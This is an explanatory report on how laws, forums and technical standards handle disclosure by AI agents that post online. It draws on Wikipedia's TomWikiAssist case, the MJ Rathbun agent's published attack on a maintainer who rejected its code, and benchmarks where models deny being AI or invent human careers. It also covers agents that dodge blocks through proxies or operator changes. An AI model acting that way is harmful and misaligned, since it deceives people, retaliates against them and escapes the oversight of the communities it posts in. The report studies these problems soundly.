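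A hobbyist's agent on a Chinese forum would therefore have to label its posts. The Polish boiler owner who used a model to translate their notes might have to do the same, because the rule applies whether or not a person supplied the facts. But plain text is especially hard to check, since copying it into a comment box removes any file metadata.

### Why these laws are hard to enforce

Intent is difficult to prove when the operator never saw the post. Under SB 1001, a prosecutor must show what the operator meant to achieve, and the operator can reply that the agent posed as a customer on its own. Maine's law is easier to enforce because using a misleading chatbot can violate it regardless of intent. However, the Maine Legislature's *Injunction; procedures* requires the Attorney General to prove intentional conduct before a court can impose the $10,000 penalty.

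Intent may sometimes be easier to prove with AI agents than with older bots, because operators write agents' instructions in plain English. A file telling an agent to "pose as a satisfied customer" would be strong evidence, if investigators could get it from the operator's computer. An operator who raises a free-speech defence may have to admit controlling what the bot posts, which *I Smell a Bot* notes could help prove unlawful intent.

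Enforcing a disclosure law requires finding the agent's operator. A plaintiff can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask a court to order the platform to identify the account holder, but Stricke notes that the First Amendment limits such orders. The platform may also have only a disposable email address for the account. Few prosecutors will spend months tracing a hobbyist over one post with a maximum penalty of $2,500. A company whose agent made 400 deceptive sales posts is a more attractive target, because the maximum penalty would be $1 million if a court counted each post as a violation.

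China makes operators easier to trace by requiring platforms to verify the identities of people who post. That solves much of the problem of anonymous operators, but it would also expose someone whose agent reports arrests. In 2018, California considered a milder version in a separate bill, AB 1950, which would have made social media sites identify automated accounts, label them and link each one to a natural person.

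Operators abroad are even harder to reach. SB 1001 protects people in California wherever the bot's operator lives, but a California court has little power over someone in another country who has no assets in the state. This weakness matters particularly because foreign interference in the 2016 presidential election was one of the reasons for regulating bots. South Korea requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative, which gives regulators someone to contact, but an anonymous operator won't appoint one.

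Regulators also depend on platforms for the login records that connect accounts to one another or to an operator. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned in 2018 that platforms had a "perverse incentive" to ignore bots, because their success depended largely on their number of active users. Prosecutors can demand records once they have a suspect, but they usually need a platform's help to notice that fifty apparently satisfied customers are agents run by one person.

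## How have forums tried to enforce disclosure, and what happened?

Forums can act against an agent without finding its operator, because they control the accounts. During 2026 several forums wrote rules for agents or AI text, and the rules differ widely in how they treat an agent that admits it is an AI.

| Forum | Main rule in 2026 | What an agent can expect if it discloses itself |
|---|---|---|
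| Reddit | Permitted automated accounts carry an [App] label | It can stay if it is registered and keeps to the rules |
| Wikipedia | Bots need approval, and AI may not write article text | A block, unless it has approval |
| EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement | Software labels posts that AI wrote | The same label as a person's AI-written post |
| r/opensource, a Reddit community | No projects that involve AI | Removal of any AI project it posts |

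The agents that became public cases either disclosed that they were AI or didn't hide it well. If a forum bans disclosed agents just as it bans hidden ones, operators have a reason to hide theirs.

### Reddit labels the bots it permits

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced the [App] label on 25 March 2026. Developers get it by registering their software. Social Media Today quotes Huffman as saying that anyone who sees the label is "interacting with a machine, not a person". This is slightly overstated, since a human moderator who runs a script can also get the label. Because the system relies largely on developers registering, users can infer little about accounts without the label.

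Reddit removes harmful bots instead of labelling them, at an average of 100,000 accounts a day. It had been removing accounts at this rate long before its new policy, according to a correction by PPC Land. The figure doesn't separate agents from simple spam scripts, or show how many operators came back with new accounts. Reddit may ask the owners of suspicious accounts to prove that a person is present, but says this will be rare.

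Huffman chose not to police AI-assisted writing across the site. He called it annoying but expects it to be part of how people communicate, and for now Reddit only wants a human behind each account. This allows the Polish boiler owner to translate notes with a model, but it also allows an operator to paste in an agent's drafts by hand. Communities can set stricter rules, but their volunteer moderators have less information than Reddit does. In January 2025, moderators reported that bot farms were using a new privacy setting to hide their accounts' posting history, one of the few things a volunteer can check.

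Covert marketing has become a bigger problem because chatbots draw on Reddit for their answers. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* describes how sellers of peptides and hormone treatments spammed a biohacking community, hoping chatbots would repeat their posts. In July 2026 Reddit said it was using language models to find coordinated promotion that older systems had missed. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) reports that Reddit's improved systems caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter, and that users saw 20% less spam than a year earlier. Reddit can presumably count only the spam it eventually recognised, so the 20% figure leaves out any it never detected.

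Reddit also removes almost 2 million inauthentic votes a day, as Social Media Today reports, a problem that labels on accounts can't solve.

Shanzila Ahmed, whose company gets brands mentioned by chatbots, told Bloomberg that Reddit had taken down some of the company's posts. The company keeps posting to replace what Reddit removes. Some of Ahmed's customers also get around the rules by creating their own subreddits, which makes them the moderators. This gives them control over much of the enforcement there, since community moderators made more than 52% of all removals in the second half of 2025, according to The Star.

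### Wikipedia and TomWikiAssist

Wikipedia has allowed bots since 2002. Its bot policy requires them to be harmless and useful, use a separate account, and get approval through a process that the Bot Approvals Group oversees. This works well for a bot with a narrow task, such as undoing vandalism. The policy is harder to apply to an agent that chooses its own tasks, because nobody can tell the group beforehand what the agent will do.

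TomWikiAssist was an agent of this kind. Its operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial software company Covexent. According to ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026), he told it to contribute to articles it found interesting and stopped watching closely after the first few edits. He found some of its articles rather odd. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* gives the fullest account of what happened next.

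1. On 6 March 2026, volunteers who check new articles recognised the agent's writing as AI-generated.
2. When they raised this, the agent replied that it was built with Anthropic's model Claude and ran on OpenClaw. It also put a notice on its user page, which said that an AI agent operated the account and took responsibility for checking its content.
3. An editor posted a string of characters designed to make Claude stop responding, and the agent went silent. Another editor, Ilyas Lebleu, blocked the account as an unapproved bot.
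4. Several days later Lebleu asked what the agent had been for. (Blocked accounts can usually still edit their own talk page.) It answered at length and named the person it said was its operator.
5. An editor tried the string again and it failed. The agent's public code showed that the operator had changed it between the two attempts.
6. The agent wrote a complaint against that editor, citing Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks, and asked someone else to file it. Editors then took away its access to the talk page.

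The agent also blogged about the block and the editors' questions. It called the block fair, but not the questions. Jacobs said he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026). The posts are therefore weak evidence of an agent acting on its own.

The agent disclosed that it was an AI only after editors had noticed its writing, but the disclosure still saved them a long argument about what they were dealing with. The agent also named its principal, which caused a separate problem because Wikipedia strictly forbids editors to reveal one another's real names. At first, nobody knew whether the name was correct or who was responsible for publishing it. The agent's promise to take responsibility also meant little because its operator had stopped reading its edits.

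On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It had disclosed nothing, made AI-generated edits to a range of articles, ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which disguise the source of traffic by routing it through home internet connections. Unlike TomWikiAssist, it stopped without arguing, and editors blocked it.

So both accounts ended up with the same penalty. ForkLog reports that Lebleu said editors had been lucky with TomWikiAssist, because other agents have an incentive to hide if disclosure leads to a ban. Two cases can't show how many agents editors miss. In a long discussion that had begun in February, some editors argued that the rule against "bot-like editing" already covered agents. Others replied that an agent can edit as slowly as a person, and one was willing to bet that anyone in the discussion could run an agent on Wikipedia undetected.

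### Removing AI text in bulk

On 20 March Wikipedia's editors also adopted Lebleu's proposal for a stricter rule on AI text. It forbids using language models to generate or rewrite any article content, whereas the old rule only forbade generating whole new articles. There are exceptions for translation and for suggested changes to an editor's own writing, provided the editor reviews the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). More than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and nearly all were in favour. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* says that TomWikiAssist was not the reason for the change, although the timing made it look that way.

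No label makes AI-written text acceptable under this rule. Editors still have to find it, and then decide what to do about everything else the same account has written. By June 2026 they had a procedure for this, in Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content. They can undo a series of edits without reviewing each one if three conditions hold:

1. The account's owner is blocked for AI use, is inactive, or has disclosed using AI and agreed to a clean-up. Failing these, other editors must have agreed to the removal at a noticeboard.
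2. If there is a block, its target has had time to appeal, usually about a week, and no appeal is under way.
3. The edits match, in timing and pattern, others that are very likely AI-generated.

An administrator can delete an article after five days if the account's owner is its only significant author and nobody objects. Anyone can restore the text, but must first check all of it against its sources and take responsibility for it.

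This is the most useful idea in Wikipedia's rules, because whoever wants to keep the article has to check it. But some accurate text disappears as a result. An editor counts as inactive if they have made five or fewer article edits in 30 days, so an occasional editor might lose good work while they aren't around to defend it. The third condition should prevent most such mistakes, if editors apply it carefully.

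Software now helps with the simplest cases. Since September 2026, Wikipedia's visual editor has warned people who paste in text containing traces of a chatbot. But an agent that submits its edits without using that editor would not see the warning.

### The EA Forum replaces honesty with a scanner

From 7 May 2026, the EA Forum's moderators required authors to say at the top of a post if a language model had written much of it. On 3 July they dropped the requirement and began scanning posts instead (Tremlett and Francis, 2026, *EA Forum LLM-use policy*). Under the requirement, some authors who had used no AI, or had used it only for research, added unnecessary notices, while low-effort AI posts opened with a claim that the author had substantially edited the text.

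The moderators had already been using Pangram, the detector that did best in Jabarian and Imas's tests, to settle doubtful cases, and had found it remarkably accurate. Pangram now scans every post, and its score determines whether readers see no label, "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI writing get no label, which should reduce false accusations. Authors can see the label on a draft before posting and can dispute it with the moderators. They can also keep rewriting an AI draft until the label disappears, though if they do this by hand they may end up doing the editing the forum wanted.

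Members disagreed about the purpose of AI-use notices. Owen Cotton-Barratt worried that readers would take a notice at the top of a post to mean that AI use is bad, so authors might avoid AI even where it would improve the post. Tremlett replied that slightly discouraging people from drafting with AI had been part of the aim. Brad West objected that a carefully checked post written with AI needs a notice, while someone can repeat an AI's mistaken research in their own words without one. Nick Laing answered that members can deal with bad research by voting, but that he wants to know whose words he is reading.

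West is right that the label is a poor guide to accuracy, but it gives Laing what he wants for posts. The forum doesn't label comments or short posts called "quick takes", and only asks authors to disclose AI use in them. An agent that only replies to people would therefore never get a label. Moderators can ban members for spam if they feed popular posts to a model to produce thoughtful replies, but the moderators would have to notice it first. The scanner is a reasonable way to handle AI-assisted writing, but it wasn't designed to find agents.

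### Exclusion, or a person who answers for the work

On 24 October 2026, the moderators of r/opensource banned any project that "uses AI, is made by AI, or is intended for AI", according to *‘Tokens Are Cheap’* (Pearl, 2026). They also banned projects and Reddit accounts less than a year old. The age limit keeps out both easily created new accounts and real newcomers, but it wouldn't have stopped most of the fox8 botnet's accounts.

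The ban mainly concerns the software, whoever posts it. A person who wrote half their program with AI would break it, while an agent that recommended a wholly human-written program might not. Critics pointed out that many of the best-known open-source projects now accept AI-written code. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, had said that month that he used Claude Code for a contribution to it. In practice the moderators look for obvious AI use, so a developer who keeps quiet about AI is better off than one who mentions it. Members who disliked the ban founded r/TrueOpenSource the same day, and the moderator who announced it wished them well. A split like this is a fairly good result, since people can choose the community whose rule they prefer.

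Other projects allow AI but require a human to take responsibility. Linux contributors may use AI tools, but only a person can sign the statement that certifies a contribution, and that person answers for it. The matplotlib project requires a human who understands the proposed change to be involved. Maintainers can enforce such a rule without a detector by asking the contributor to explain the code and rejecting the contribution if the explanation is poor. Agents can produce plausible explanations too, so the rule works best when maintainers know the contributor.

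Even this approach can burden second-language writers most if it covers prose as well as code. In July 2026, developers of the main Haskell compiler discussed a draft policy on language models. Moritz Angermann objected on the Haskell mailing list (2026) that the draft didn't account for people who use a model to put documentation into natural English, which he would be happy for them to do. He also wanted evidence for the draft's claim that models make different mistakes from people. Another developer replied that people who delegate their writing don't learn to write better.

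### MJ Rathbun

The case of the agent MJ Rathbun shows why a project might want an agent to have an identifiable human operator as well as an AI label. The agent was open about being an AI when it submitted code to matplotlib in February 2026, but nobody there knew who ran it. After Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, the agent researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking his character.

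Its operator came forward anonymously six days later and published the agent's instruction file. The file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to hold strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. The Shamblog, Shambaugh's own site, finds no sign of the tricks people normally use to get around a model's safeguards. The standard version of the file invites an agent to edit its own instructions, and the operator didn't know when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared.

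Shambaugh thinks the agent probably wrote and published the attack by itself. The agent was active on GitHub at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the post appeared eight hours in. It produced long posts faster than a person could have researched and written them, and in a different style from the operator's. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand.

The activity record shows that software was running, but somebody could still have told it to retaliate. The operator could send it messages throughout, nobody has its private logs, and an anonymous person's statement and instruction file could both be invented. Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. These are the estimates of one well-informed person who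 was also the target.

Knowing that the author was an AI did help Shambaugh. He writes in The Shamblog that he understood at once that the rant didn't come from an obsessive human who might hurt him. But he had no one to complain to, and had to publish an appeal to whoever owned the agent. The operator saw the criticism, told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running. The operator received Shambaugh's request to shut it down only after coming forward, and the account then went quiet.

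Shambaugh contrasts this with a mistake by the news site Ars Technica, where a reporter covering the attack used quotations that AI had made up. Readers knew whom to blame, the reporter apologised, and the site withdrew the article. Shambaugh wants rules that let people trace an agent to its owner and require platforms to enforce this.

### When hiding pays

A little arithmetic shows when Lebleu's worry about concealment is justified. Suppose that hidden posting is worth 10 to an operator if nobody catches the agent. If the forum does catch it, the operator gets nothing from the posts and pays a penalty of 5, such as the loss of a well-established account. With a 30% chance of being caught, hiding is worth

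0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5.

An operator who cares only about this total will disclose the agent only if open participation is worth at least 5.5. If the forum bans disclosed agents, open participation is worth nothing, and the operator does better by hiding the agent until the chance of being caught reaches two thirds. These numbers are invented. In general, if hidden posting is worth *B*, the penalty is *C* and open participation is worth *V*, the operator does better by hiding whenever the chance of being caught is below (*B* − *V*) / (*B* + *C*).

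| Value of open participation | Chance of being caught at which hiding stops paying |
|---|---|
| 0 (disclosed agents are banned) | 67% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 5.5 | 30% |
| 8 | 13% |

A forum that can't catch more agents could try a harsher penalty. But if it bans disclosed agents and catches 30% of hidden ones, the penalty would have to rise from 5 to more than 23 before hiding stopped being worthwhile. If the forum allowed disclosed agents and open participation were worth 4 to their operators, a penalty of 10 would be enough. Few forums can threaten an anonymous operator with anything worse than losing an account, so making disclosure more attractive is often easier.

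How well a forum can encourage disclosure by welcoming labelled agents depends on what the operator wants. Jacobs wanted to fill gaps in Wikipedia, which his agent could do just as well with labelled edits. According to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), the agent skipped the approval process because it was slow, so it might have used a faster one. But a company's fake customer reviews are valuable only if they seem to come from customers, so the company has no reason to label them and the forum has to rely on catching it. Operators between these two cases gain less from participating openly because disclosure reduces readers' trust.

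The model understates the value of hiding in some ways. In the model, a caught operator loses everything, but the Zurich researchers' accounts argued with people for months before anyone exposed them. If an operator has already gained 6 of the 10 by the time of the ban, hiding is worth 7.3. And if the operator can replace an account effortlessly, the penalty is close to zero, so hiding is worthwhile under a ban whenever the chance of being caught is below 100%.

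In other ways the model is too pessimistic about disclosure. Some operators will disclose because the law requires it or because they think it is right. An agent may also disclose itself regardless of its operator's preference, as TomWikiAssist seems to have done. An operator with fifty accounts also runs a greater risk of being caught than an operator with one, because links between the accounts can expose them all.

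The model also leaves out the forum's workload. Making disclosure worthwhile means letting more agents in, and someone has to review what they post. A small project with two overworked maintainers may reasonably ban agents even though it knows that some will then post without disclosing themselves.

### What enforcement costs

Volunteers do most of the enforcement. By late March 2026, the Wikipedia discussion about agents had more than 140 comments from over 36 people. The Wikipedian judged that TomWikiAssist had caused far more drama on its talk page than damage to the encyclopedia. An agent can keep arguing for as long as its operator pays for the computing, so editors who want to save time should probably block it first and leave its complaints unanswered, as they eventually did with TomWikiAssist.

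Reddit hopes to save moderators time with Rules Hub, an optional tool that uses language models to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a community's rule. The older tool looked for particular words and patterns. Reddit had tested Rules Hub in more than 700 communities by August 2026, and moderators decide whether it removes offending posts or only flags them (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*). For rules about agents, flagging is safer, because Orenstein and Birman's attacks easily misled models that read posts.

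Even a low rate of false accusations would affect many people. Reddit had 121.4 million daily users at the end of 2025, so if its systems wrongly suspected one in ten thousand of them, more than 12,000 people would have to prove they were human. When Huffman announced the new checks, one user described losing an Instagram account to this kind of mistake. PPC Land reports that she sent in videos of herself but couldn't get the account back or reach a human to appeal to.

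Members also accuse one another of being AI agents. Under Shambaugh's post about MJ Rathbun's operator, a commenter recommended their own, safer agent software. Another reader took them for an AI agent, which the commenter called defamation. The commenter seemed to admit that AI had written the comment, but insisted that a person was behind it. If so, the accuser had mistaken a person posting AI-written text for an agent.

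Reports can be malicious as well as mistaken. Reddit plans to treat even informal remarks that an account looks like a bot as a signal, so a group that dislikes someone's opinions could try to trigger a check on them. Huffman's announcement included no specific safeguards against this. Under Wikipedia's presumptive-removal guideline, editors who remove text should link to a discussion that clearly justifies the removal, so the accused person can read the evidence and answer it. That takes longer than pressing a report button, and a forum with tens of thousands of comments a day could manage it only for its most serious cases.

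## Can disclosure be built into agents?

Moderators would have fewer accusations to settle if agents identified themselves. A model's developer can train it to admit that it is an AI, and an agent's provider can make it sign its web requests so that sites recognise it. Both methods work best when the operator cooperates, because an operator who wants an agent to pass as human can often override the training with a one-sentence instruction and can leave the signature off.

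### What developers tell their models

Anthropic publishes a "constitution" that describes how its model Claude should behave. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a rule that Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who "sincerely wants to know", even while playing another AI persona. Claude must also never deceive people into thinking they are talking with a person. A company can therefore give Claude another name and personality, but that persona cannot claim to be human when somebody sincerely asks.

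The word "sincerely" allows for fiction, since a player who asks a game character whether it is human may not want a factual answer. The word "user" is harder to apply on forums. An agent's user is arguably its operator, while a member who asks "Are you a bot?" is a third party whose question the agent reads on a web page. The ban on deceiving "the human" seems to protect that member too, and an agent that writes "Mine did that last winter" arguably violates the ban even if nobody has asked whether it is a bot.

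OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, uses a "chain of command". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and that the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. Instructions can come from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models, or from users. A developer can therefore make the model keep up a human persona only where no higher-ranking rule forbids it. Someone who connects their own agent to an OpenAI model probably counts as the developer, so whether OpenAI's honesty rules outrank developer instructions matters more than how those rules are worded.

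### Whether models admit it when asked

*RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, tests whether models follow such rules. The researchers asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say to find out if they were talking to an AI. Only 31% of the 3,152 replies asked directly. Another 18% asked about the other party's life, for example whether they were married, and 11% set a task such as joining a video call. More than a third didn't probe explicitly. People were less direct in dating scenarios, probably because the question might offend a real match. Forum members may hesitate for the same reason, so a rule that agents must answer truthfully when asked will help only some of them.

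The researchers then asked 17 text models the direct questions. Each model had a role, such as a bank's customer service agent or an AI companion, but no instructions about disclosure. The share of answers in which a model clearly said it was an AI ranged from 8% to 92%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest, while GPT-5.1 reached 86%, Claude Opus 4.6 66% and the older GPT-4o only 13%. Google's models were among the lowest. The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model, and even Haiku disclosed less than half the time for some questions.

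The best three text models and the best three speech models were then tested under harder conditions. They disclosed that they were AI in 75–91% of conversations when given no role and in 52–78% when given one. Adding the sentence "Never say you are AI" cut the rate to 3–27%. Opus 4.6's rate fell from nearly 90% to below 5%.

The benchmark counts only explicit admissions as disclosure, so an evasive answer scores the same as a claim to be human. Opus may have dodged the question more often than it lied, which would make its result a less clear breach of Anthropic's rule than it appears. An evasive answer might at least make a forum member suspicious. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better or worse.

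### Professional personas

Members often ask about experience instead, as in "Did you have the operation too?" Diep (2025), who works at Google, tested questions closer to this one in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*. Diep asked 16 open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) four questions about their knowledge and its limits, including how they had acquired it, but never asked outright whether they were AIs.

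The models acknowledged being an AI in at least 99.8% of answers when they had no persona or were instructed to be an AI assistant. When the instructions described a human professional, they did so in 36% of answers, with rates of 60% for a financial advisor and 24% for a neurosurgeon. On the first question, models given the neurosurgeon persona acknowledged being an AI in only 3.8% of answers, and some described a medical school and a surgical residency.

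These results show how easily an operator can make a model claim a human past. They don't show how often models invent one unprompted, because Diep's instructions explicitly gave them human careers. Averaged over the four professions, the share of answers in which a model disclosed that it was an AI ranged from 2.8% to 74.2%, and model size made little difference.

Diep also tried changing the neurosurgeon's instructions.

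| Instructions | Answers that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| Original persona | 22.7% |
| "You are roleplaying as" instead of "You are" | 12.4% |
| Original persona plus "Always prioritize honesty" | 26.2% |
| Original persona plus "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 66.6% |

A general request for honesty barely helped, while a specific one nearly tripled disclosure. The effect of the specific request varied by model, from a fall in disclosure of 8 percentage points to a rise of 89.5. Operators who want an honest agent should therefore write a specific disclosure rule into its instructions, then test the agent with questions members are likely to ask.

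### Answering is different from volunteering

An agent can answer every question truthfully and still post for months without telling anyone that it is an AI. A model that follows Gausen and colleagues' approach can keep a persona's name and manner, and admits that it is an AI only when someone asks. For the agent to disclose this without being asked, somebody has to program it to identify itself in its first message or on its profile.

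Few companies seem to build disclosure into their agents. Staufer and colleagues' AI Agent Index found no documented default disclosure for 21 of 30 agents. Only 23% of the companies replied when asked to correct their entries, and four made substantive comments, so a few agents may disclose themselves even though their documentation doesn't mention it. The makers of Browser Use instead advertise its ability to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent. The index describes products at the end of 2025, so it can't show whether Article 50 has changed their behaviour.

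Almost all of the 30 agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google trained their models to identify themselves whenever they write to strangers, many agents would start disclosing, including those whose operators had never thought about it.

A determined operator could still avoid this in several ways:

- They can instruct the model to hide what it is, which worked well against even the best models in *RealityTest*.
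- They can switch to an open-weight model that rarely discloses, or retrain one until it never does. The model's developer can't see this happening or withdraw the model.
- They can have software delete any admission before the agent posts. This works with any model, however well its developer has trained it.

A company that runs its own model can at least look for customers who tell the model to pose as human, and close their accounts. That would be less effective against someone who spreads the work over several companies' models, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

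### How an agent signs a request

The software that connects an agent to a website can also identify it, regardless of what the model writes. Many agents already send a name with each request, but any program can send the same name. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* compares this to someone in a costume shouting that they are a police officer. A cryptographic signature is more like a badge that others can check against a database.

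The main proposal for such signatures is Web Bot Auth. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the current version. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. A signed request involves six steps.

1. The agent's provider creates a pair of linked keys. The private key makes signatures and stays secret, while the public key lets anyone check them.
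2. The provider publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a known address on its website.
3. When the agent requests a page or submits a form, its software signs a short piece of data. This includes the name of the site it is contacting, the directory's address, and the times when the signature was made and will expire.
4. The software sends the signature with the request, along with the directory's address and a code that shows which key it used.
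5. The site fetches the public key from the directory, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature.
6. If the signature is valid, the site knows which directory the request belongs to. It can then admit, limit, label or refuse the agent under its own rules.

Even a small forum could check a signature from an agent it had never encountered, because the site and the agent need no earlier arrangement. *terms.txt* (2026), a paper on how sites could set terms for agents, describes a prototype of about 550 lines of code that checks signatures, publishes terms, records an agent's stated purpose and issues receipts. Forums that use a service such as Cloudflare could have it check signatures for them.

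### What a signature proves

The site can draw different conclusions depending on what it receives.

| What the site receives | What it can conclude |
|---|---|
| A valid signature | Someone with a key from that directory signed the request |
| A signature that fails the check | The request hasn't proved where it came from, and may be forged, altered or out of date |
| A signature whose key the site can't get | Nothing yet, since the directory may be offline |
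| No signature | Nothing, since the sender could be a person, a simple script or an agent in hiding |

The last row shows the main limit on using Web Bot Auth to enforce disclosure. Meunier and Major say that a missing signature isn't evidence that a visitor is automated, human or evasive. They designed the system for honest operators who want sites to recognise their agents. A banned operator can abandon its directory and set up another.

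A valid signature also doesn't necessarily prove that an agent sent a particular comment. Under the minimum requirements, the signature covers the site's name but not the content of the request, which includes the comment's text. Anyone who obtained a signed request could attach its signature to a different comment until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. They also let agents sign a fingerprint of the content, but don't require it, because most automated traffic only reads pages. A forum that wants to verify which agent sent a comment should require the fingerprint.

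Even then, the signature doesn't show who decided what to post. Somebody with a speech impairment might tell an agent exactly what to write, and that post would carry the same signature as one the agent composed on its own. A label based on signatures should therefore read "posted through an AI agent", not "written by AI". Signatures are more useful for votes, which have no text to examine. A forum could leave signed upvotes out of its counts, which is much of what GovAI wanted from verifiable labels. Votes from agents that don't sign would still be counted as human.

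### Who the agent acts for

A signature from ChatGPT Agent identifies OpenAI, but not the customer who gave the agent its instructions. Web Bot Auth provides no way to state on whose behalf an agent acts, and *terms.txt* lists a standard format for this as missing. The software company WorkOS reports that Cloudflare is experimenting with an extra line in each request that identifies the company running the agent and describes how it will use the content. In WorkOS's example, the line names OpenAI, so the customer would still be anonymous.

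Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to one human being, because sites could track that person around the web. They suggest that a key should represent a role, a company or a piece of software. The retired plumber in Lyon could publish a key for "home-repair agent" and give the forum's moderators a private contact address. Readers would see the label, and moderators could still reach the plumber if the agent did harm.

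Other proposals would attach more information to an agent. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues suggested giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier. People dealing with the system could use the identifier to look up its safety record or find out whom to contact if it malfunctions. Such identifiers would suit forums better than a signature shared by every customer of a large company, but somebody would have to maintain the records and decide who may read them.

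The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 suggest EU identity wallets, apps that hold official credentials, as another way for agents to prove whom they represent. A wallet could link an agent to a person or company whose identity a government has checked. This would make it much easier to hold an operator responsible than a web address does. But it would endanger operators with good reasons to stay anonymous, unless the forum could confirm that a responsible person exists without learning who it is.

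### Who signs, and why others don't

Adoption is growing from a very low base. ChatGPT Agent, the only agent in the index that signed its requests, was in Cloudflare's first group of signed agents with Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser, according to WorkOS. On 4 May 2026, Google published instructions for checking its agents' signatures, according to its *Changelog*. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that only some requests from its Google-Agent are signed. The proposal is still a draft. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it in September 2026.

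Agents that identify themselves often get worse treatment than those that don't. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) compared how websites responded to fifteen declared identities and found that about one site in five refused an agent that declared itself to be AI. Most of these refusals weren't in any published policy, and they stopped when the agent claimed to be an ordinary browser. The refusals came largely from a few intermediaries that filter traffic for many sites, so a forum's owner might be turning honest agents away without having decided to.

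The study covered popular websites and a sample of less popular ones, not forums in particular. But its result gives providers the same reason to hide their agents that Wikipedia's blocks give operators. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says that website operators can no longer tell people, legitimate agents and content scrapers apart. Signatures would help sites recognise legitimate agents, and a site that refuses unverifiable names might accept signed ones. But the site could also use signatures to block agents more reliably, so providers will have little reason to sign unless signed agents get something in return, such as permission to post in a section set aside for them.

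### People who pose as agents

An AI label can be false too. Moltbook was meant only for agents, but its sign-up checks were better at finding a human behind an account than at showing that an agent wrote the posts. A person could easily send the registration request with a script.

Li's *The Moltbook Illusion*, from Tsinghua University, classed 54.8% of the site's accounts as human-influenced. That category can include real agents whose operators told them to comment on a thread, so the study doesn't show how many accounts were people pretending to be agents.

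Signatures wouldn't settle the question either. A person who runs an agent at home holds its private key and can use it to sign anything they type. If a company holds the key, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT Agent, a customer can tell the agent to post text word for word. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can also use an agent's verified identity. The paper argues that sites for agents need a separate check that a language model is taking part, just as human sites use puzzles to check for a person.

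Someone on a human forum might falsely label their own post as an AI's to avoid blame. They could publish an attack like the one on the matplotlib maintainer, then claim that an agent had acted alone. This excuse would do little to protect them if the forum held operators responsible for whatever their agents posted, because they would face the same penalty whether they or an agent had written the attack.

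## Can forums verify people instead?

Forums can recognise agents that sign their requests, but have no reliable way to find the ones that hide. Some platforms are therefore trying to verify people instead, and they treat every other account as unverified. This can make it much more expensive to run a thousand hidden agents, but it can't stop a verified person from letting an agent post for them.

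Reddit announced a limited form of human verification in March 2026, alongside its label for permitted bots. Reddit asks for proof that a person is behind an account only when the account shows signs of automation, and it may restrict an account that fails. According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, the checks use Face ID and passkeys for now, but Reddit is considering other methods. Slashdot quotes Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, as saying he wants to confirm that there is "a person behind the account, not who that person is".

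| Method | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Someone probably unlocked a device | Whether the same person runs fifty other accounts |
| Personhood credential | One distinct person obtained the credential | Who that person is, and who writes the posts |
| Government ID | A document names a particular person | Who writes the posts |

### Passkeys

A passkey replaces a password with a private key and a public key, like those agents use to sign requests. The user's phone or password manager keeps the private key and gives Reddit the public one. To check the account, Reddit sends a random number, the user unlocks the device with a face, a fingerprint or a code, and the device signs the number. Biometric Update quotes Huffman as saying he likes this method because "a human has to touch or do or look at something".

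But the same human can pass the check again for the next account. PPC Land explains that a passkey indicates a human was probably involved but doesn't prove that two accounts belong to different people. The Zurich researchers could have passed such a check for all 34 of their accounts in a few minutes. A passkey check is therefore most useful against operators who register accounts in bulk and never look at them.

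Even this light check may be unpopular. Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian wrote that he didn't know how to "sell face-scanning to redditors", according to Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026). With Face ID, the phone compares the faces and Reddit receives no picture, but this will only reassure users who know about it and believe it.

### How a personhood credential works

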